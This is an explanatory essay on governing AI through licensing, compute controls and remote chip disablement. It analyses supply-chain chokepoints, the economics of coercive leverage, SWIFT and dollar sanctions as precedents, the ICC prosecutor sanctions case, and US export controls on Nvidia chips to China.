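# Licensing, compute controls and remote disablement of AI: who holds the veto and how it can be used as leverage

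## How control over a necessary input becomes power over others

Licensing, compute controls and remote disablement are ways of governing artificial intelligence (AI) by giving someone the power to refuse. Under a licensing rule, nobody may train, release or export an AI model without official approval. Compute controls restrict who can obtain compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Remote disablement means stopping or slowing hardware or software from a distance after it has been delivered. Supporters of these measures usually want a way to stop a dangerous system or a reckless developer before harm occurs.

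Whoever holds a power to refuse can bargain with it. An official who can withhold a licence can ask for favours in return for granting it, and a state with the only factories able to make a certain part can ask for political concessions. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain, network or legal process that others must pass through and that one or a few actors can close. Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions by threatening to close it. The key holder is the person, firm, agency or state whose consent others need, whether the key is cryptographic or legal.

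### How a frontier model is made and served

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developers first choose a structure, a body of data and a training method. During training, thousands of chips process the data and adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts well. Cheaper further training then makes it more useful. Anyone with the finished weights and enough compute can run the model.

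Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where a copy of the model computes a reply, so the developer can close an account or withdraw a model at any time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips. Running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, but serving millions of people takes a great many copies, and most AI compute goes to answering requests.

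OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and lease the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, about the power draw of 1.5 million American homes. By Epoch AI's count, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. Any of them could cut off a customer by disconnecting the machines, without knowing anything about the model running on them.

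Behind the data centre stands the chip, and behind the chip a short list of suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) divides an AI chip into logic, which does the computing, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic and does the packaging. It depends in turn on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered market shares for the whole chain, mostly for 2025:

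| Step | Who could refuse | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Primary gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Plants in Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% between them |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| AI accelerators (finished AI chips) | The largest designer | about 86% |
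| Cloud infrastructure | The three largest providers | 63% between them |
| Use of frontier models | The most-used developer | 19% |

The last row is the weakest because its data come from a single platform that routes requests to many models. It is still clear enough that control becomes more concentrated from the chatbot towards the raw materials. Akimitsu scores each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410 and advanced packaging 8,100.

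Which supplier matters most depends on what is scarce at the time. Epoch AI found that chip packaging was the scarcest input from late 2024 to early 2025, and that memory then became the scarcest, with a shortage likely to last through 2027.

Governments can add chokepoints by requiring a licence to export a chip or release a model. China has already done this with a raw material, gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Political scientists call it weaponized interdependence when a state uses its central place in a network to watch or exclude others. Engineers have also proposed building a chokepoint into the chip itself, which would stop working unless it kept receiving a signed digital permission, called an operating licence.

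### Why compute looks governable

The case for governing AI through its hardware rests on four properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues set out. Compute is detectable, because a large training cluster fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts or more. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, a few firms dominate its supply. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, notes that some steps in the compute chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use products on the international nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59.

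Algorithms, data and skilled researchers are harder to control than chips. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm or dataset can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled researchers are harder to count than chips, and a free country can't as easily stop them from working for others.

Leverage depends mostly on excludability, the ability to deny others access. Detection and measurement mainly help whoever controls access to find the right target, and concentration determines how few people have that control. Hardware control therefore fails once a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them, because a copy can run on a small number of chips and no one can recall it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's openly released Llama 2 Chat model with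 one chip and $200. Some specialised models also need little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, the leading general model of its day.

The people who made this argument also warned about it. Sastry and colleagues explored a mechanism that would share the "start switch" for very large training runs among several parties, each with a digital veto. They observed that this could restrain a lone reckless actor, but could also put "enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They also warned that attackers might seize a remote kill switch, companies might attempt regulatory capture (steering a regulator to serve their interests over the public's), and governments with central control might suppress dissent. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a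 shorter version of the case, added that officials could find more openings for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* has nineteen co-authors, including Heim and Anderljung. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in who gets to build large models. The paper raises this itself and calls it healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

A veto strong enough to stop a dangerous developer or system is also strong enough for its holder to abuse, and better engineering does not remove this dilemma. A minister might order a data centre to disconnect a laboratory that is about to release a model able to design pathogens. Another minister might give the same order because the laboratory's chief executive criticised the government. The technicians would do the same thing in both cases, and it would work equally well.

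### What a threat is worth

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) analyses coercion between states by starting from the target's choice. The target can accept the demands of whoever controls a necessary input, or refuse and lose access to it. It will comply only if that leaves it no worse off than refusing. The most the holder can extract is therefore what the target would lose by switching to the best substitute it can find. During the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were attacking it, and Britain, which had no comparable source of support, agreed to withdraw its troops.

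For a country that a rival threatens to cut off from certain imported inputs, Clayton and colleagues derive the loss as

loss = β × (1 / (σ − 1)) × log(1 / (1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened inputs, σ measures how easily other inputs can replace them, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how output grows with inputs. The loss is measured in log consumption, so small values approximate the proportional fall in consumption. For inputs that make up a tenth of spending, the loss is about 2.6% times β if substitution is easy (σ = 5) and about 21% times β if it is hard (σ = 1.5). As σ falls towards 1, the loss grows without limit, and at 1 or below the country cannot produce at all without the missing input.

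AI hardware sits near that end of the range, at least in the short run, so prices are a poor guide to leverage. Akimitsu illustrates this with gallium. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium accounts for a tiny share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely matters to the chipmaker. But a chipmaker that needs gallium and has none cannot finish the chip at any price.

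A hypothetical firm loses $10 million for every day it goes without a certain supplier, and it needs 200 days to find and set up a replacement. Denial would cost it $2 billion, so it would pay at most that much to avoid denial. A stockpile covering 150 of those days would leave only 50 days of losses and lower the maximum to $500 million. If the firm were certain that the threat was coming, the stockpile would be worth up to $1.5 billion to it. The two sides would presumably settle below these limits, and the figures leave out any extra cost of the new supplier.

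Control over running AI hardware gives far more leverage than control over shipments, whether it is used for safety or extortion. A country that can no longer buy new chips can keep using those it has stockpiled or installed. But a developer loses its computing power immediately if its cloud provider cuts it off or its chips stop working because they lack an operating licence.

Carrying out a threat also costs the holder money. Suppose the supplier in the example earns 2 million dollars a day from this customer. Carrying out the threat for 200 days would cost the supplier 400 million dollars, and if it cannot bear that loss, the customer can simply wait. Clayton and colleagues note that a holder might carry out an expensive threat anyway because it deals with many targets over many years, and those that see it back down once may expect to get away with refusing too. Another reason, which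 seems at least as important for AI, is that the party giving the order is often not the one losing the money. When a government agency tells a chip company to stop selling, the company's shareholders bear most of the cost.

A threat also has to include a condition the target can meet. If nothing the target does will restore supply, the holder has denied it something but gained no control over its conduct. The condition is a practical, though imperfect, test of motive. A holder that would restore supply once the developer fixed a safety fault is using the veto as its supporters want, while one that would restore it in return for a payment or a vote at the United Nations is using it as leverage.

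Targets adapt after a cut-off or when they expect one. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models one country's power over another first in the short run, when nobody has time to respond, and then over longer periods, when buyers find other sources and the power shrinks. For advanced chips, this adjustment takes a very long time. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC has raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion and twelve plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), yet its share of world contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported. Still, each use of a veto gives its targets, and everyone who fears being next, a reason to develop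 alternatives. A government that uses its control over chips in trade disputes may therefore have less control when it needs to stop something dangerous.

### Five questions to ask of any veto

Some vetoes are much easier to abuse than others. Five questions reveal the differences, whether the thing withheld is a bank transfer, a shipment of chips or a signed permission.

1. Who holds the key? It may be one official, a company, a state, or a group under threshold control, where any k of n holders must agree before anything happens. It matters whether the holder pays for its own refusals.
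2. What triggers its use? A published test, such as a failed safety evaluation, tells developers how to stay clear of the veto. Open discretion lets the holder name its price.
3. How narrowly can the holder aim it? Export controls fall on whole countries and organisations partly because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, governments cannot reliably see what a chip is doing once it has left. A tool that could stop one training run would spare the hospital using the same kind of chip. It would also make it cheaper to single out a critic.
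4. Who can review or reverse the decision, and how fast? Sastry and colleagues recommend judicial review, internal inspectors general and public reports. Speed counts as much as independence: the firm in the invented example gets little from a court that rules after 200 days.
5. How soon can targets do without what the holder withholds? The answer depends on stockpiles, rival suppliers and technical progress. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given level of ability every year, while the compute needed for the most capable models keeps rising. A developer cut off today may well reach the present frontier with the chips it has, some years late, and still be unable to catch up with whoever kept their supply.

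## Financial sanctions and the SWIFT network: what they teach about controlling compute

The United States and its allies cut adversaries off from payment networks well before anyone proposed similar controls on AI chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) used that record to explain when a state can turn a shared network against its other users. Since then, several targets have tried to escape this control, and their attempts give some evidence of how long such a veto stays effective.

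### What SWIFT and dollar clearing do

To pay a bank in Seoul, a bank in Milan must move the money and also tell the Korean bank, and any banks in between, who is paying whom and how much, in a form they can trust. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, handles these messages. It is a cooperative of banks, with headquarters near Brussels, that carries payment instructions, authenticates the sender and keeps a record, but does not hold or move the money.

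Payments in dollars are usually settled through the United States, even when neither party is American. A foreign bank without direct access to the American settlement systems keeps an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank that has it. When an Italian bank sends dollars to a Korean bank, the correspondent bank lowers the Italian bank's balance and either raises the Korean bank's balance or passes the payment to another bank that can. This process is called dollar clearing. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) that the dollar is on one side of nearly 90% of all foreign exchange transactions.

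The US Treasury can forbid American banks to hold an account for a foreign bank. It can also threaten banks in third countries that keep dealing with a sanctioned party, a practice known as secondary sanctions. A European bank that must choose between its Iranian customers and its dollar accounts will almost always keep the accounts.

The US government alone controls dollar clearing, but SWIFT is subject to Belgian and EU law, so the United States has had to find other ways to influence it, and it has found several.

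### How a hub forms, and who can use it

Many scholars of globalisation expected economic networks to spread power out. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but thought there were several possible hubs and that the imbalance would shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman use network theory to argue that economic networks concentrate power instead. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In most large human networks, a few nodes have a very large number of ties while the rest have few.

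Hubs form for several reasons. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Each new user makes a service more useful to all the others, so users converge on one. The operator of a busy node also learns more from its traffic and improves the service faster. Once a hub exists, a challenger with a better product must still persuade many users to leave together.

SWIFT became the kind of chokepoint its founders wanted to avoid. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank built a private messaging system, and its rivals worried about depending on it. A group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973 partly for that reason, and put it in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, the year of its first message. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries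 and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. Regulators contributed to this growth. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that it held a monopoly and made it widen access, and still more institutions came to depend on it.

A hub gives a state two kinds of power. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect. Whoever has access to the hub can read what passes through it, including traffic between two foreign countries. The second is the chokepoint effect, the ability to shut others out of the hub or punish them for using it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by its purpose, which is to gain a bargaining advantage.

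To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. It also needs a domestic agency with the powers and staff to give the hub orders, and laws that allow it to do so. This second condition explains why some governments with jurisdiction over a hub could not make full use of it. A huge share of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, and after 2001 the National Security Agency read a great deal of it. But the United States had committed itself to leaving online business largely free of government control, and it had few legal tools for making those companies cut other countries off. The EU had SWIFT on its own territory but no equivalent of the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, and it acted only when its members agreed unanimously, under American prodding.

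Some markets, such as oil, have many sellers and buyers and no hub that controls them. Farrell and Newman describe their two case histories as a check on whether the theory is plausible. The cases show that the mechanism exists, but they can't show how often a state gets what it wants by using it.

### From watching payments to stopping them

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company that only carries other people's calls. It kept to this position for nine years, with help from inside the US government. In an interview with Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell recalled that the Treasury then saw protecting the financial system from US security agencies as part of its job.

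After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury reversed its position and served SWIFT with subpoenas. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a complete copy of its data at a backup centre in Virginia. The programme stayed secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in 2006. European politicians protested over privacy, and the United States sent its secretaries of state and the treasury to defend the arrangement. European governments mostly came to accept it, provided the United States shared what it found.

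A decade later, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. According to its 2010 report, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used the network. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a campaign group led by former American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping to finance a nuclear weapons programme. Within days a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

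This threat had a condition that the target could meet. Iran's foreign minister insisted that any nuclear agreement lift sanctions. The 2015 agreement did so, and Iranian banks returned to the network in 2016. Iran was also losing oil sales and access to dollars at the time, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the exclusion from SWIFT alone.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, although the European governments wanted to keep it. The EU updated a law forbidding European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but SWIFT still suspended the main Iranian banks that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman judged that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to move SWIFT against united European opposition, but in 2018 it succeeded. Formal jurisdiction over SWIFT gave Europe less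 of a veto than the theory would suggest, because SWIFT's member banks needed their dollar accounts and Washington controlled access to them.

Russia was the largest target. Western politicians discussed removing it from SWIFT in 2014, after it seized Crimea, but held back. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, had promised a reaction "without limits". After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The EU at first spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European buyers paid for Russian energy through them. Its own dependence on that energy therefore limited how far it cut Russia off. The International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. The war continued, and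 the economy shrank by between 1 and 2%, largely because Russia kept earning money from energy.

### What the targets and their neighbours built

France, Germany and Britain responded to the 2018 sanctions by setting up a company called INSTEX in January 2019, so that trade with Iran could continue without payments between Europe and Iran. If a French firm owed money for Iranian goods and an Iranian firm owed a German firm for medicine, INSTEX would have the French firm pay the German one, and a sister institution in Tehran would have the Iranian buyer pay the Iranian seller. INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners wound it up in 2023.

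The channel worked as designed, but hardly anyone dared to use it. A European company with American customers risked losing them if it traded with Iran, whatever route the money took. The channel also needed Iranian exports to offset European ones, but American sanctions had already stopped most European purchases of Iranian oil.

Russia and China did better because they could direct their own banks. Russia began building a domestic replacement for SWIFT in 2014, and by 2021 it carried about a fifth of the country's internal financial messages. China opened CIPS, its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, in 2015. CIPS clears payments in yuan, so its closest American counterpart is CHIPS, the main private clearing house for dollars. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, more than twice its 2021 total. It averaged around $100 billion per working day, compared with about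 $1.8 trillion at CHIPS. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions over SWIFT.

A separate payment route doesn't protect a bank that still needs access to dollars. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that served Russia's war industry. During 2024 Chinese banks delayed or refused many payments from Russia, including payments in yuan, because they wanted to keep their dollar accounts.

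Central banks have also diversified their reserves. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of reserves whose currency is known fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 58% in 2024. Most of that decline came before 2022. Much of the shift was into smaller Western currencies, and only about 2% of reserves are in yuan. Central banks have bought unusually large amounts of gold since 2022, presumably partly because a foreign government can't freeze gold stored at home.

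The dollar's share of reserves has fallen by about half a percentage point a year, a rate that would bring it below half around 2040. A single determined target adapts much sooner, as Russia did when it moved most of its trade with China out of dollars within about two years. Leverage over the rest of the world has lasted longer because banks still want to use the system that other banks use.

The slow trend may not continue. Fishman argues that a chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, not just market leadership. If so, a currency could remain the world's most widely used and still lose most of its coercive force. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay until staying is more burdensome than leaving, when many might leave together. They think America's European allies are the most likely to trigger this, because those allies could build credible alternatives. INSTEX is weak evidence on that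 point, because it shows only that Europe was unable or unwilling to accept the burden in 2019 for a fairly small trading partner.

### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" could face fines or prison, so these financial sanctions also covered software.

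Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that Khan had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment. Banks in Britain, Khan's home country, had blocked his accounts.

Microsoft later told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, appearing for Microsoft at the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's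 hearing *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), said that the response to the sanction had been the court's. According to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company afterwards apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence about its dealings with the court and asked the committee to correct the record. It returned to its 2025 wording, but maintained that the ICC decides which of its users have access.

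These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Everyone agrees that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, and that Microsoft and the court discussed it beforehand. Microsoft's denial concerns its services to the ICC as a whole, which is compatible with one user losing access. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the decision. If Microsoft did, a company enforced an American order inside an international court. If the court did, it removed its own chief prosecutor's account, perhaps to protect everyone else's. That would reflect better on Microsoft but would hardly be more reassuring for its customers, because the threat would have worked without the supplier having to carry it out.

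Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade* reports that Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the government whether Dutch citizens could lose their Microsoft and bank accounts in the same way. The question is fair, although disconnecting one official is a much smaller step than cutting off a whole country.

The order did damage beyond what it spelled out. Quell found that two American human rights organisations had stopped working with the court, and that staff at one of them no longer answered emails from court officials. Another group moved its money out of American banks for fear it would be seized. An investigation of atrocities in Sudan, which had nothing to do with Israel, also stopped.

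Lawyers call this overcompliance, and it happens because an intermediary can lose far more from a penalty than it earns from a customer. Suppose a customer brings a bank $50,000 a year in profit, and the bank sees one chance in a thousand that serving this customer will lead to a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $1 million, twenty times the profit, so the bank closes the account even though keeping it would probably be lawful. Actual penalties can be even larger. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. When a government keeps its rules vague, intermediaries exclude more customers than it ordered them to, and it doesn't have to defend the extra exclusions in court.

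Relief from the sanctions came one person at a time. Eric Iverson, the American prosecutor on the Sudan case, sued and won temporary protection that covered nobody else, then later obtained a licence from the Treasury's sanctions office (Associated Press, 2025). The government that imposed the sanctions thus also decided who could be exempted. By the end of 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, judges under sanctions were still insisting that their work would go on. The sanctions had made the court's work much harder but had not made it give up the warrants.

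### Payments stop at once, chips keep working

A bank disconnected from SWIFT feels the effect the same day, because new payments need new messages. The network supplies a continuous flow, whereas chips are a stock that keeps working after the seller stops selling.

| What the holder refuses | What the target still has | When the loss begins |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT messages or dollar clearing | Domestic payments and other currencies | Immediately |
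| New AI chips | Every chip already installed or stockpiled | Gradually, as rivals add more |
| Cloud computing or access to a hosted model | Any data and code it copied elsewhere | Immediately |
| Operating licences for its chips | Working chips until the current licence ends | At the next renewal |

The second and fourth rows differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. Two countries have 100,000 AI chips each. The first can buy no more, and 5% of its chips fail every year. After three years it has about 86,000, so it can still do nearly everything it did before. But if the other country has doubled its stock each year, it has 800,000, and the first has about 11% as many. Export controls (covered in a later section) therefore do more to hold a country back than to stop it. If the first country's chips instead needed 30-day operating licences and the issuer refused to renew them, all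 of them would stop working within a month.

Remote disablement would thus make the use of chips already sold depend on renewed licences, which appeals to anyone who wants to be able to halt a dangerous system. It would also give chips the kind of central hub that makes finance easy to weaponize. The licensing server would have to record which chips requested licences and when, and perhaps where they were, so its operator could monitor them even without ever refusing a renewal, a panopticon effect. SWIFT suggests how that could develop. The authorities first obtained its data to find terrorists, and eleven years later the same network was used to shut out a country's banks.

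SWIFT put a backup data centre in Virginia for sound technical reasons, which gave American officials an easy legal route to its records. Newman told Krugman that governments also look for influence through the nationality of a company's board members. A chip-licensing body could likewise be based in Geneva and governed by a council of many states, yet in practice answer to whichever country hosted its backup server or could punish its engineers.

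The comparison between financial sanctions and compute controls is weaker when it comes to how a target can escape them. A rival payment system is fairly easy to build but nearly useless until others join, which was INSTEX's difficulty. Making a rival chip is extremely hard, but its owner can benefit from it even if no one else adopts it. To escape American chip controls, China therefore needs factories rather than a coalition. Farrell and Newman noted that a 2018 American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, appeared to have prompted a major rethink of China's reliance on foreign chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether the controls on China are as potent as the theory of weaponized interdependence has led their supporters to believe.

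The timing also differs. Banks had been joining SWIFT for decades before anyone used it against them, and by then leaving was expensive. Buyers of a chip with a built-in off-switch would know about the switch before paying. Some would immediately look for another supplier, so the leverage might start to weaken before anyone used it. A seller could hide the switch, but being found out would presumably hurt the seller far more than disclosing it.

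The scholars who developed the theory have grown more worried about what happens when every country learns to use economic dependence as leverage. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, describes how the United States is now subject to such leverage itself, with China's control of critical minerals as the main example. Brad Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, still considers American economic leverage unrivalled, but regards China's use of its minerals against Trump's tariffs as a more important precedent than the tariffs themselves.

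Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, applies the point to chipmaking machines. American pressure keeps ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. If Congress extends the ban to older machines, China may respond by withholding rare-earth metals. Each government builds chokepoints to protect itself, but others see them as threats and have reason to build more of their own. Farrell and co-authors call this an economic security dilemma, after the older idea that one state's weapons make its neighbours arm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* now counts access to frontier models among the chokepoints. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) extends the theory to how Washington governs at home.

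Good intentions do not resolve the dilemma. Farrell observes that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good, and sometimes had trouble seeing that others might doubt their legitimacy. An American promise to disable foreign chips only in an emergency would meet the same doubt. In 2012 Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT over the country's nuclear programme, with Europe's agreement, and regained it when Iran accepted limits on that programme. Two years after the banks returned, a new American president had them removed again, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with the deal.

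## US export controls on AI chips: access as a bargaining tool

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China. The officials who wrote the rule presented it as a security measure that was not open to bargaining. Within three years their successors were trading parts of it for minerals, money and a share of the Chinese market. By December 2026 Congress was close to removing some of their discretion over the rule.

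### How a chip export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export control system. A seller checks a chip's specifications against a published control list, then where the chip is going, who will use it and for what. If that combination needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then refuses, approves, or approves with conditions. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant has to show that its case is exceptional, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials free to decide either way.

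BIS can require one company to get a licence for a certain product without issuing a new rule. It does this by sending the company a letter, and the requirement applies at once. The company has little recourse, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review.

The United States controls chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad needs an American licence if its makers used certain American software or equipment, as TSMC does.

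Chip designers, TSMC and the suppliers of its machines could also refuse. Those suppliers are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to ship its most advanced machines to China. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, two major Chinese chip companies, on its own control list in 2025. But the American rule also covers many products from these places, so Washington mostly sets the policy and the other governments decide how willingly to follow it.

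### The first controls and the chips built to fit under them

The Biden administration said the October 2022 rule was meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, slowed the data links on its best products and legally sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

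A year later BIS dropped the test of data links and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

Any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a score of about 15,832. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion and scores 2,368, just below a second limit of 2,400 that applied to some weaker chips. But the formula left out memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. That made it useful for answering users' requests, which depends more on memory speed than training does.

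| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed, terabytes per second | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.4 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again from July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8.0 | No sales |

In this period the veto served its stated purpose, though clumsily. China lobbied hard for better chips, according to Khawam, but Washington kept tightening the rules. The weakness was the published limit. It let Nvidia know exactly what it could sell, as a predictable rule should, but it also let the company's engineers design chips to fit the limit.

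### The AI Diffusion Rule: compute by country

The Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world in January 2025, in its last days. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. About 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, would each receive a quota of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips.

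A country could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. Trusted cloud companies could build beyond the quota, though they would have had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in the United States and the allied group. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the training of frontier models in friendly countries. Both aims concern security, but the rule also gave Washington leverage over a hundred governments that had not been accused of wrongdoing.

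The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier. That same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced large AI deals. The United Arab Emirates would be able to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the Saudi agreement involved more than $80 billion of investment between Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Emirates could thus import ten times as many chips in one year as the basic quota would have allowed them in total through 2027.

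Egan supports such partnerships if they come with security conditions, and argues that supplying other countries keeps them from turning to China. The deals were still a different kind of veto from a quota, because each government has to find out what Washington wants from it instead of reading published terms that apply to its whole group. Egan observes that the Diffusion Rule, though withdrawn, had shown other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute.

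### The H20: blocked, released and taxed

BIS told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the H20 now needed an export licence, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the administration changed its mind and promised to grant the licences.

US officials gave two explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips had been part of a trade agreement under which China resumed shipments of rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the H20 as a negotiating chip. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a strategic explanation, arguing that it was better to preserve American leverage by having Chinese AI run on American chips than to hand the market to Huawei.

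In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia described the arrangement to investors later that month, the government had published no regulation to put it into effect.

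The deal brought in very little money. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, officially on security grounds, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. A 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

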